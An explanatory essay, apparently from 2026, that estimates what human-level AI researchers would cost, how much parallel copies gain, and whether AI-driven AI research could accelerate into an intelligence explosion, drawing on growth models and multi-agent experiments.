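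These doubts are no reason to expect the price to stop falling, since distillation and better chips would still be available and the system itself could help lower it. But they make a 13-fold fall every year look optimistic for research work, and a rate nearer 5-fold seems more reasonable until there is data on complete projects.

### What the owner gives up

To run a copy of a human-level system, its owner pays for electricity and chips and also gives up whatever else those chips could have done, which economists call the opportunity cost. While a chip runs an automated researcher, it can't serve a customer or help train the next model.

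The opportunity cost can be much higher than the running cost. Suppose an hour of engineer-quality work costs the owner $5 to produce, and customers would pay $100 for it. Using another hour for the owner's own research costs $5 if it has spare chips, but $100 in lost sales if every chip is already serving customers. Chips seem to be scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A human-level system would probably add to the shortage, since many employers would want it. Until there were enough chips to meet demand, its price could stay near the wages of the people it replaced. Better software doesn't remove this cost, because the owner can also sell the extra work it gets from each chip.

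Developers already give up a lot of possible revenue for research. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures published by the data-graphics site Voronoi, so research and development took about 60 percent of the total. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent an even larger share of their much smaller budgets on research, about 78 and 95 percent respectively. Epoch AI found that final training runs were only a small share of this research spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier developers also need to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, so automated researchers would compete for chips with their own experiments.

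A developer could also buy or rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Some companies rent capacity even to competitors in AI, as SpaceX now does to Anthropic and Google. But most of the remaining chips are already in use, so a developer that wanted them quickly would have to outbid the current users.

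Half of Anthropic's $40 billion annual budget is about $2.3 million an hour. If an hour of human-level work cost $10,000, that money would keep about 230 automated researchers running around the clock. If the cost then fell 13-fold a year, the same budget would pay for about 3,000 after one year and 39,000 after two. If it fell 4.7-fold a year, the budget would pay for about 5,000 after two years. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and if that continued, both two-year figures would be 16 times as large.

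If the first system instead costs $40 an hour, the top of the range calculated from GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the same half of the budget would pay for about 57,000 automated researchers on the first day. That is more than five times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies. To run the automated researchers, Anthropic would have to give up half of the computing it now uses to serve customers and develop its next models. It would do so only if it expected their research to be worth more than its cost of $20 billion a year.

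## What do copies gain by working without pause and in parallel?

Four differences between a copy and an employee affect how much research a company would get from those 57,000 automated researchers. A copy needs no sleep or leave, and it may think faster than a person. Its owner can also run many copies at once and give all of them what one has learned.

### Longer hours and faster thought

A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a copy that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, or about 4.6 times as many if the employee takes five weeks of annual leave. Working without pause can't add more than that, and some counts of AI workers already include this gain. For example, Epoch AI counted all 24 hours of GPT-5's day when it compared the model's daily output with the thoughts of a person who works eight hours. The figure of 57,000 researchers doesn't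 include the gain, so they would work as many hours as about 240,000 people on 40-hour weeks.

An employer could get round-the-clock work by hiring people in shifts, but each shift would have to pick up someone else's train of thought, while a copy continues its own. A problem that needs 1,000 hours of continuous thought takes a person 25 weeks at 40 hours a week, while a copy that thinks at the same pace finishes in about six. Working without pause is therefore best treated as a modest gain in speed.

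Faster thinking could add much more, since Amodei expects copies to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Current models are not clearly that fast. At 40 tokens a second, a copy writes 144,000 tokens an hour, nearly five times as many as a person would at Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, and a copy would need between 40 minutes and seven hours to write that many. If it needs seven hours, a copy working nonstop for a week does only 24 hours' worth of human work.

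Running a copy faster also costs more per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens at normal speed and $80 in a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. At full speed, a fast copy produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price, so it costs as much to run as five ordinary copies. Whether it is worth more than those five depends on how well they work together.

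### Passing on what one copy learns

Suppose a researcher needs 200 hours to learn a large body of code. A thousand new researchers would spend 200,000 hours on it. One copy of an AI could spend the 200 hours and then write a guide for the other copies. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading a 50,000-token guide costs 40 cents per copy, or $400 for a thousand copies.

Economist Phil Trammell notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new instances can start with identical weights and contexts and can share code and experiment logs, without years of education. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. However, a written guide doesn't pass on everything a copy has learned. To give every copy a skill that one acquired through practice,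 the developer may have to train the weights further, which takes longer than sending a file.

AI agents can already share useful findings quickly. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), four agents spent 96 hours trying to make the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. When one agent found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes.

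### Why number and speed differ

Growth models usually describe the effect of adding researchers with a parallel penalty, λ, which is at most 1. If *n* copies work at once,

$$\text{joint output} = n^{\lambda} \times \text{output of one copy}$$

At λ = 1, a thousand copies produce a thousand times as much as one. At λ = 0.5 they produce about 32 times as much, and at λ = 0.3 about 8 times. A single copy working a thousand times as fast would produce a thousand times as much at any λ, as long as it never had to wait for anything.

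Part of the penalty for working in parallel comes from duplication. Trammell notes that a factory with twice the inputs can make everything twice, but a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing. The rest comes from steps that have to be done in order. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Faster engineers would finish each round sooner, but adding more engineers might not shorten the rounds.

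Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, describes the second problem. As *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* explains, Gene Amdahl showed in 1967 that if a share σ of a job has to run in sequence, extra processors can speed it up by at most 1/σ. If 5 percent of the job is sequential, the limit is 20 times. For very large teams, this is much stricter than a constant λ. At λ = 0.5, a million copies produce a thousand times as much as one, and a hundred million produce ten thousand times as much. Under Amdahl's law, with 5 percent of the work sequential, neither team could produce more than 20 times as much as one copy.

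Trammell argues that at any moment only a finite number of researchers can work productively, though better tools for dividing and combining their work can raise that number. He thinks growth models are wrong to leave out this ceiling. If he is right, an estimate of λ from small teams will probably be too optimistic for a team of a million.

Amdahl's law also limits the speedup. If a researcher spends a tenth of a project waiting for experiments that don't run any faster, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if thinking takes no time.

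At λ = 0.5, five ordinary copies of Fable 5.2 produce 2.2 times as much as one, while a single fast copy that costs the same as all five produces up to 2.5 times as much. The fast copy is the better buy if λ is below about 0.57 and the work rarely has to wait.

This changes what the previous section's budget would buy. At $40 per million tokens, half of Anthropic's computing budget pays for about 57 billion tokens an hour, enough for roughly 400,000 copies to write 40 tokens a second each. The table compares their output with that of the 10,000 people at the leading AI companies. It includes the copies' extra hours and assumes that copies and people have the same λ.

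| λ | Output relative to present staff, at a million tokens per hour of human work | At 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 times | 240 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 38 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 18 times |

At λ = 0.5, having 40 times as many workers multiplies output by 6.3, not much more than the factor of 4.2 from working without pause. A developer with this budget could gain as much by cutting the tokens needed for each task to a tenth as by running a hundred times as many copies.

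### What keeps a tireless team waiting

Automated researchers have to wait for experiments, and some experiments are long computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. The number of available chips also limits how many experiments can run at once. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold, though the extra tokens may have made the experiments better.

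Human review can also slow the work. If an hour of an agent's work takes five minutes to review, a week of nonstop work takes 14 hours. A reviewer with a 40-hour week could keep up with fewer than three such agents. *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026) describes how tiring this is and cites the programmer Simon Willison, who found that running four agents at once wore him out by 11 in the morning. Copies could review one another, but they might share blind spots. Three independent reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, but three copies that always miss the same flaws would still miss one in ten.

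Trammell makes a similar point about ideas, since current AI instances have highly correlated biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is far easier to change than a brain. That would raise λ but lose some of the advantages of identical copies, because a lesson learned by one model may not transfer neatly to another.

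Agents also lose direction on long tasks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on what to do when the model ends its turn before finishing the work or becomes more cautious as a run goes on. An agent that stops early can sit idle all night if nobody restarts it, which eliminates the gain from longer hours.

In teams, a lack of organization can make this worse. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that agents without assigned roles chose small, safe changes over large, complex tasks. Cursor gave them a tool for waiting on one another's work, but they rarely used it. The company then split the work between planners and workers. In a later test, Cursor had its old and new teams build a database program using only the program's documentation, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80 percent of a hidden set of tests in four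 hours, whereas Cursor had to pause the old one before its second hour. Better organization alone can therefore make a large difference to λ.

Coordination uses computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures while holding the total number of reasoning tokens equal. It found that team overhead ranged from 58 to 515 percent of a single agent's work, depending on the team's structure, and that the number of exchanges grew as a power of the number of agents. On a short task, a team may therefore spend most of its effort on coordination. The trials used an average of only 4,800 tokens, so they are weak evidence about projects that last for days.

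### Large teams in 2026

The best evidence that agents can work together for days comes from formal mathematics, in which a program such as Lean checks every step of a proof. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Over 11 days in August 2026, the agents wrote about six billion tokens and proved some 29,500 intermediate theorems used in the final proof. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

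The agents had failed in earlier runs, in which they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and others. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the platform, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by their proofs. An agent can look up which statements still need a proof, so it doesn't have to remember the whole project or ask the others.

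Anthropic later repeated the proof with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. But they had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. An automatic system also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

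The two runs allow a rough estimate of λ. The 1,000 agents finished about nine times as fast as the original team. They wrote about 19,000 tokens a second, compared with about 6,300 in August, so writing faster accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three came from needing less text, probably in large part because of the newer model and the material from the earlier proof. If the original team's "dozens" of agents means between 24 and 100, the team grew by a factor of 10 to 42. If that growth produced only the threefold gain in writing speed, λ is 0.3 to 0.5. Crediting it with the whole ninefold gain would put λ between 0.6 and nearly 1, which is almost certainly too high.

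The 1,000 agents averaged only 19 tokens a second each. Some probably spent a lot of time waiting for Lean to check their work or for the lead to assign them more. When Anthropic put teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. It solved this by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

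Axiom Math's project was larger and relied more on people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, and the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems that the work exposed in the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and reports that the agents started from a blueprint. The project shows how quickly people and agents together can get through a huge body of known work, but not how long the agents would have taken alone.

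A large team of agents can produce new ideas as well as check old ones. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI's figures in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents ran at once for 88 hours, formalizing the result took another 17 hours, and the whole effort used 130 billion tokens. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, that many tokens would correspond to 130,000 to 1.3 million hours of human work, or roughly 70 to 700 years of one person's time. OpenAI has not given a matching result for 100 or 1,000 agents, so it is impossible to say how much the additional agents contributed.

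### Research without an automatic check

In all three projects, a computer could check whether work was correct, which solves several of the problems above. People don't have to review every step, the checker catches mistakes even when all the copies share them, and agents can safely build on one another's results. The Fermat and Axiom teams also knew from the start that their theorems were true, and they had a published route to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, though he thinks we learn a great deal about formalization.

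A checker can be used to verify that work is correct, but not that it is worth having. Buzzard and six other mathematicians raise this concern in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn that formalizing everything as quickly as possible could waste resources and, more likely, would do lasting damage. An AI company with 400,000 copies would have the same problem, because it would have to choose which of their many results to build on.

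Controlled experiments suggest that teams depend heavily on good feedback. Park and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar puzzle games, comparing those that could share their findings with equal numbers that worked alone. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent agents, and five solved as many as 33. In one game, 64 agents working alone all failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65 percent of trials. This result is a clear exception to Naam's argument that extra agents mostly solve problems faster and add little ability on harder ones.

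The games also show that an estimate of λ depends on what is counted. Going from three agents to five raised the share of games solved from 4.6 to 8 percent, slightly more than proportional to team size. But the larger team used three times as many tokens, so λ is only about 0.5 when measured against tokens. Two team sizes and one model are too few to establish its value, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a developer with a fixed number of chips.

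Communication helped only when each agent had enough computation to explore on its own. Independent agents did better at first, and five agents sharing the computation of one did worse than a single agent working alone. The benefit also depended on whether the agents could tell a better solution from a worse one. In the digit-recognition task, which had a precise score, the communicating agents got their program down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human entry. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks in which partial solutions are hard to rank, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

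Results on ordinary software are less encouraging. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, each as a single agent and as a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. Vals AI suggests that raising a single agent's reasoning effort may be a better use of the money.

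Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Agents cooperate well when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but they struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived colleagues with no hierarchy. Proving a lemma can be handed off as a clear request, while deciding over several months which line of research to abandon is more like work among colleagues.

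AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can measure whether new code trains a small model faster, so large teams of agents should do well at improving that code. It is much harder to check whether an idea that works on a small model will still work on a large one, or which of many promising ideas deserves an expensive test. A λ estimated from formal proofs is therefore probably too high for AI research as a whole.

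Trammell says researchers have barely studied how far research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Park and colleagues' digit-recognition task comes close to this experiment, but it used only one team size, and none of their teams had more than five agents.

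## When does AI research done by AI speed itself up?

A company with hundreds of thousands of tireless copies of a human-level AI would do more research than its human staff could, even if the copies lost much of their efficiency by working in parallel. But this alone would speed up research only once. In a fast takeoff, the research also has to improve the copies enough that each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

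The best-known example of such a loop goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems that are just as good then take over the design work. After two years their computers run twice as fast, so they can do the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The times have a finite sum:

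$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Computers would pass every finite speed before the four years are up. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), he credits Solomonoff with the argument and quotes the series from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky.

Solomonoff's own version is less abrupt. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it, and every two years once there are as many AI computer scientists as human ones. The pace also depends on how much is spent on machines. In his main example, 10,000 human-equivalent machines cost $100 million and their owners spend $10 million a year on more. His equations then reach infinity after about 11 years, or after more than 21 years if the owners spend a tenth as much. Solomonoff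 took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid before then, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in those 11 years.

The four-year series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of design work, and that nothing except design work takes time. If either assumption is far enough off, the series has no end point. If each doubling needs twice as much design work as the one before, the designers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. If instead each doubling includes a year of building factories, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year, and ten of them take about 12 years.

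### The growth equation

AI research done by AI speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, even if ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50 percent more than the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, for a total of eight months.

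Economists write this as a growth equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work on AI uses a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computation. *L* is the amount of research labor, λ is the parallel penalty, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The new term is β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the proportion by which efficiency rises each year:

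$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, software four times as efficient improves half as fast in percentage terms. In Jones's theory, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only because the number of researchers keeps growing.

Now let AI do all the research. If *C* is the computing power that runs the automated researchers, the amount of labor is *L* = *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

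$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

On fixed hardware, *C* doesn't change, and the growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress speeds up. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The exponent on *A* is therefore above 1 exactly when

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

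This ratio, *r*, is the returns to software research. When research labor grows at a steady rate, each doubling of it eventually brings *r* doublings of efficiency. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labor.

Some papers define *r* differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.1, while the ratio used here is 1.2. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up, but an estimate of one can't be used in a formula written for the other.

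The next table compares two cases with λ = 0.6. In both, AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | β = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 | β = 0.75, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.93 times as long | 1.11 times as long |
| Tenth doubling, compared with the first | 0.54 times as long | 2.5 times as long |
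| Ten doublings, in total | 7.5 times the first | 16.7 times the first |
| Twenty doublings, in total | 11.2 times the first | 63.9 times the first |

Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. In the right-hand column, humans don't limit the pace, but progress still slows with every doubling.

For the first thousandfold gain, though, the starting speed can matter more than *r*. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025 and guesses that full automation could cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take seven and a half months at an *r* of 1.2 and less than a year and a half at 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 3.7 years and 8.3 years respectively. So with the faster start, even progress that is slowing down reaches a thousandfold gain sooner than accelerating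 progress does with the slower start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats the starting speed as very uncertain and assumes that full automation speeds up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

The parallel penalty would also make an explosion less dramatic. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, which corresponds to an *r* of 3 with no parallel penalty. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.6, those four would take about 23, 17, 13 and 10 days.

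### What is the evidence on *r*?

Forethought collected estimates of *r* from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. The best-documented estimate is for image recognition, where the computation needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a median *r* of 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4.

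| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold together | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate in the last row is the roughest, and Forethought warns readers to be especially cautious about it. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives the estimate of 4.

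The report then adjusts these figures upward. Gains from fine-tuning, from better tools around a model and from faster running multiply with gains in training, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Measures of efficiency also leave out new capabilities, which could plausibly double *r* again. With these adjustments, the report's best guess for *r* is 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress with a growing supply of chips, which let them run more experiments. Forethought therefore lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed.

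That final range runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it barely favors either outcome. The adjustments are judgments, and each is big enough to turn a fizzle into an explosion or the reverse. The measurements have problems too. Most of the AI data concern the cost of training a system, while the loop in the equation depends on the cost of running one. Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure effort. If the average newcomer to image recognition was less able than the people already there, effort grew more slowly than the head count and the true *r* is higher, while abler newcomers would make it lower. For language models, the most relevant case, the report could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested a value at least as high as for images.

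Later work hasn't added much independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20 percent. But their paper draws heavily on the same estimates as the earlier report, so its agreement with that report doesn't confirm it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, argues that the data are weak and the models are a poor fit. It finds the case for an *r* above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, and concludes that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question than further work on old data. That seems right, because an experiment could hold the chips constant and vary only the amount of research, which never happened historically.

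### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth it requires. He grants that AI may reach roughly human level, but challenges the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such growth is rare and seldom lasts, so he wants strong evidence for it. One of his examples is a 1960 paper in which an accelerating curve fitted to world population reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

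His main evidence against sustained acceleration is that research gets harder in almost every field. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

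Thorstad correctly uses the chip figures to criticize Bostrom's example of an 18-month takeoff, which assumes that human effort was constant. That effort was rising steeply, so resistance to improvement was rising too, and the curve that reaches infinity at 18 months is unsupported.

Thorstad makes a similar point about Chalmers, whose argument for an intelligence explosion rests on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability explains why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so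 it doesn't show that the thesis would hold through a long series of improvements.

Chalmers had already described how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might produce only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains kept halving, no generation would ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original system.

But harder research doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. In the growth equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and progress can still accelerate if the workforce grows fast enough. In Thorstad's chip figures, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. That is far below the threshold of 100 percent and corresponds to an *r* of about 5, which is also Forethought's estimate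 for the chips used in AI. Adding this rate to Solomonoff's series moves the end point from 4 years to 4.7. Factories are a much bigger obstacle to that loop than the shortage of ideas.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The equation avoids this problem by counting copies, but that also means it can't show that intelligence will explode.

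The remaining objection is that *r* has to stay above 1 for long enough. Forethought accepts that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since any set of chips has some best possible software. It gives two reasons to think this limit is well above the first human-level systems. People vary widely in ability, with no sign that the best are near a ceiling. And developers will probably train the first such system with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting some room for improvement, but neither shows how many times efficiency can double before *r* drops below 1. With ten doublings, the loop could improve efficiency about a thousandfold while still speeding up, but with two it would start to slow after a fourfold gain.

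Ord notes that past measurements of returns, which cover only a limited range, can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. So Thorstad has a good case against being confident that an explosion will happen, but a much weaker case that *r* is below 1 today.

### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately went back into research. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers find a better method, build a new system with it and then put that system to work. Ord shows that accounting for these rounds changes the results the equation can give.

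If a system starts at level 1 and each round adds the square of its current level, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. At six months per round, this takes three years. The growth is much faster than exponential, but the level is finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months, because it assumes that the system feeds its gains back infinitely often in a finite time.

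Ord proves that growth without bound in a finite time requires two things. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them have a finite total, and the improvements must add up to more than any fixed limit. In symbols, if *Tₙ* is the length of round *n* and Δ*Aₙ* is the gain it brings,

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Large gains can't make up for slow rounds. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter. These times shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and the system would pass every finite level in that time even if each round added only the same small amount.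 Chalmers's shrinking percentages fail the other condition, since they add up to only 21 percent however quickly the rounds go by.

Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold in Solomonoff's example. If the speeds of successive generations of computers grow as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the rounds shrink too slowly for there to be an end point. If the speeds grow as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the first round takes two years, the end point comes after about 3.3 years.

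A shrinking doubling time does not imply a shrinking generation time. In the squaring example, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round lasts six months, because each round contains more and more doublings. Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that growth will ever reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continued, the system would improve about 300-fold within a year but never reach infinity.

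Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to design, and a better way of training a model takes months to develop. An AI system can rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions within seconds, but such changes soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same.

In response to the problem of long training runs, Forethought argues that developers can use gains in training efficiency to shorten them. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Developers would also have more reason to finish quickly, since a system could be out of date within weeks. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. With a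 fixed number of chips, cutting a 60-day run to a single day would use up nearly six doublings of efficiency. Ord also expects run times to reach a lower limit.

If rounds do reach a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into a new exponential. In Ord's description, progress starts at the rate that human researchers can sustain. It then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, and only this phase looks like the classic intelligence explosion. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a constant, much higher rate, and it finally levels off as the software nears its limits.

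A fast takeoff needs either enough rounds of improvement within a few months or a very large gain from each, but not infinite growth. To improve a thousandfold in a year, a developer with three-month rounds needs a 5.6-fold gain from each of the four. With monthly rounds, a 1.8-fold gain is enough, and with two-week rounds, about 1.3-fold. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, can take effect without a new training run, so some rounds can be shorter than others. But in Forethought's example with an *r* of 3, efficiency doubles in under five days by the fifth doubling. If training a new model still took two months by then, efficiency could keep doubling that fast only through improvements that need no retraining, or through single rounds that bring a dozen doublings or more.

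### More researchers or better ones?

In the equation, *A* measures efficiency. When it doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers, each as able as before. Ord therefore says the usual model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ten doublings produce about a thousand human-level researchers for every one at the start. With a λ of 0.6, they do 64 times as much research.

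A workforce of this size might outperform any large organization of humans, which would already make it superintelligent by some definitions, including the one Genewein and colleagues use. But it need not contain a single system that far exceeds the best human scientists. Solomonoff was more optimistic about scale. In a note added to his paper, he argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words. In the equation, this would mean a λ above 1, which the teams of agents built so far haven't come close to.

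Chalmers separates speed from intelligence for a similar reason. He points out that either could explode without the other, though they would work well together. In his combined example, each generation is twice as fast as its designers and 10 percent more intelligent, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, the machines would think about a thousand times as fast as the first ones but be only 2.6 times as intelligent, and it is unclear what that second figure would mean in practice.

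Forethought tries to make *r* account for better AI researchers as well as more of them. It counts an improvement in capability as a doubling of the software if the improvement raises the total output of AI thinking as much as doubling efficiency would. Nobody has a good way to measure such doublings, so the report's estimate of their effect is a guess.

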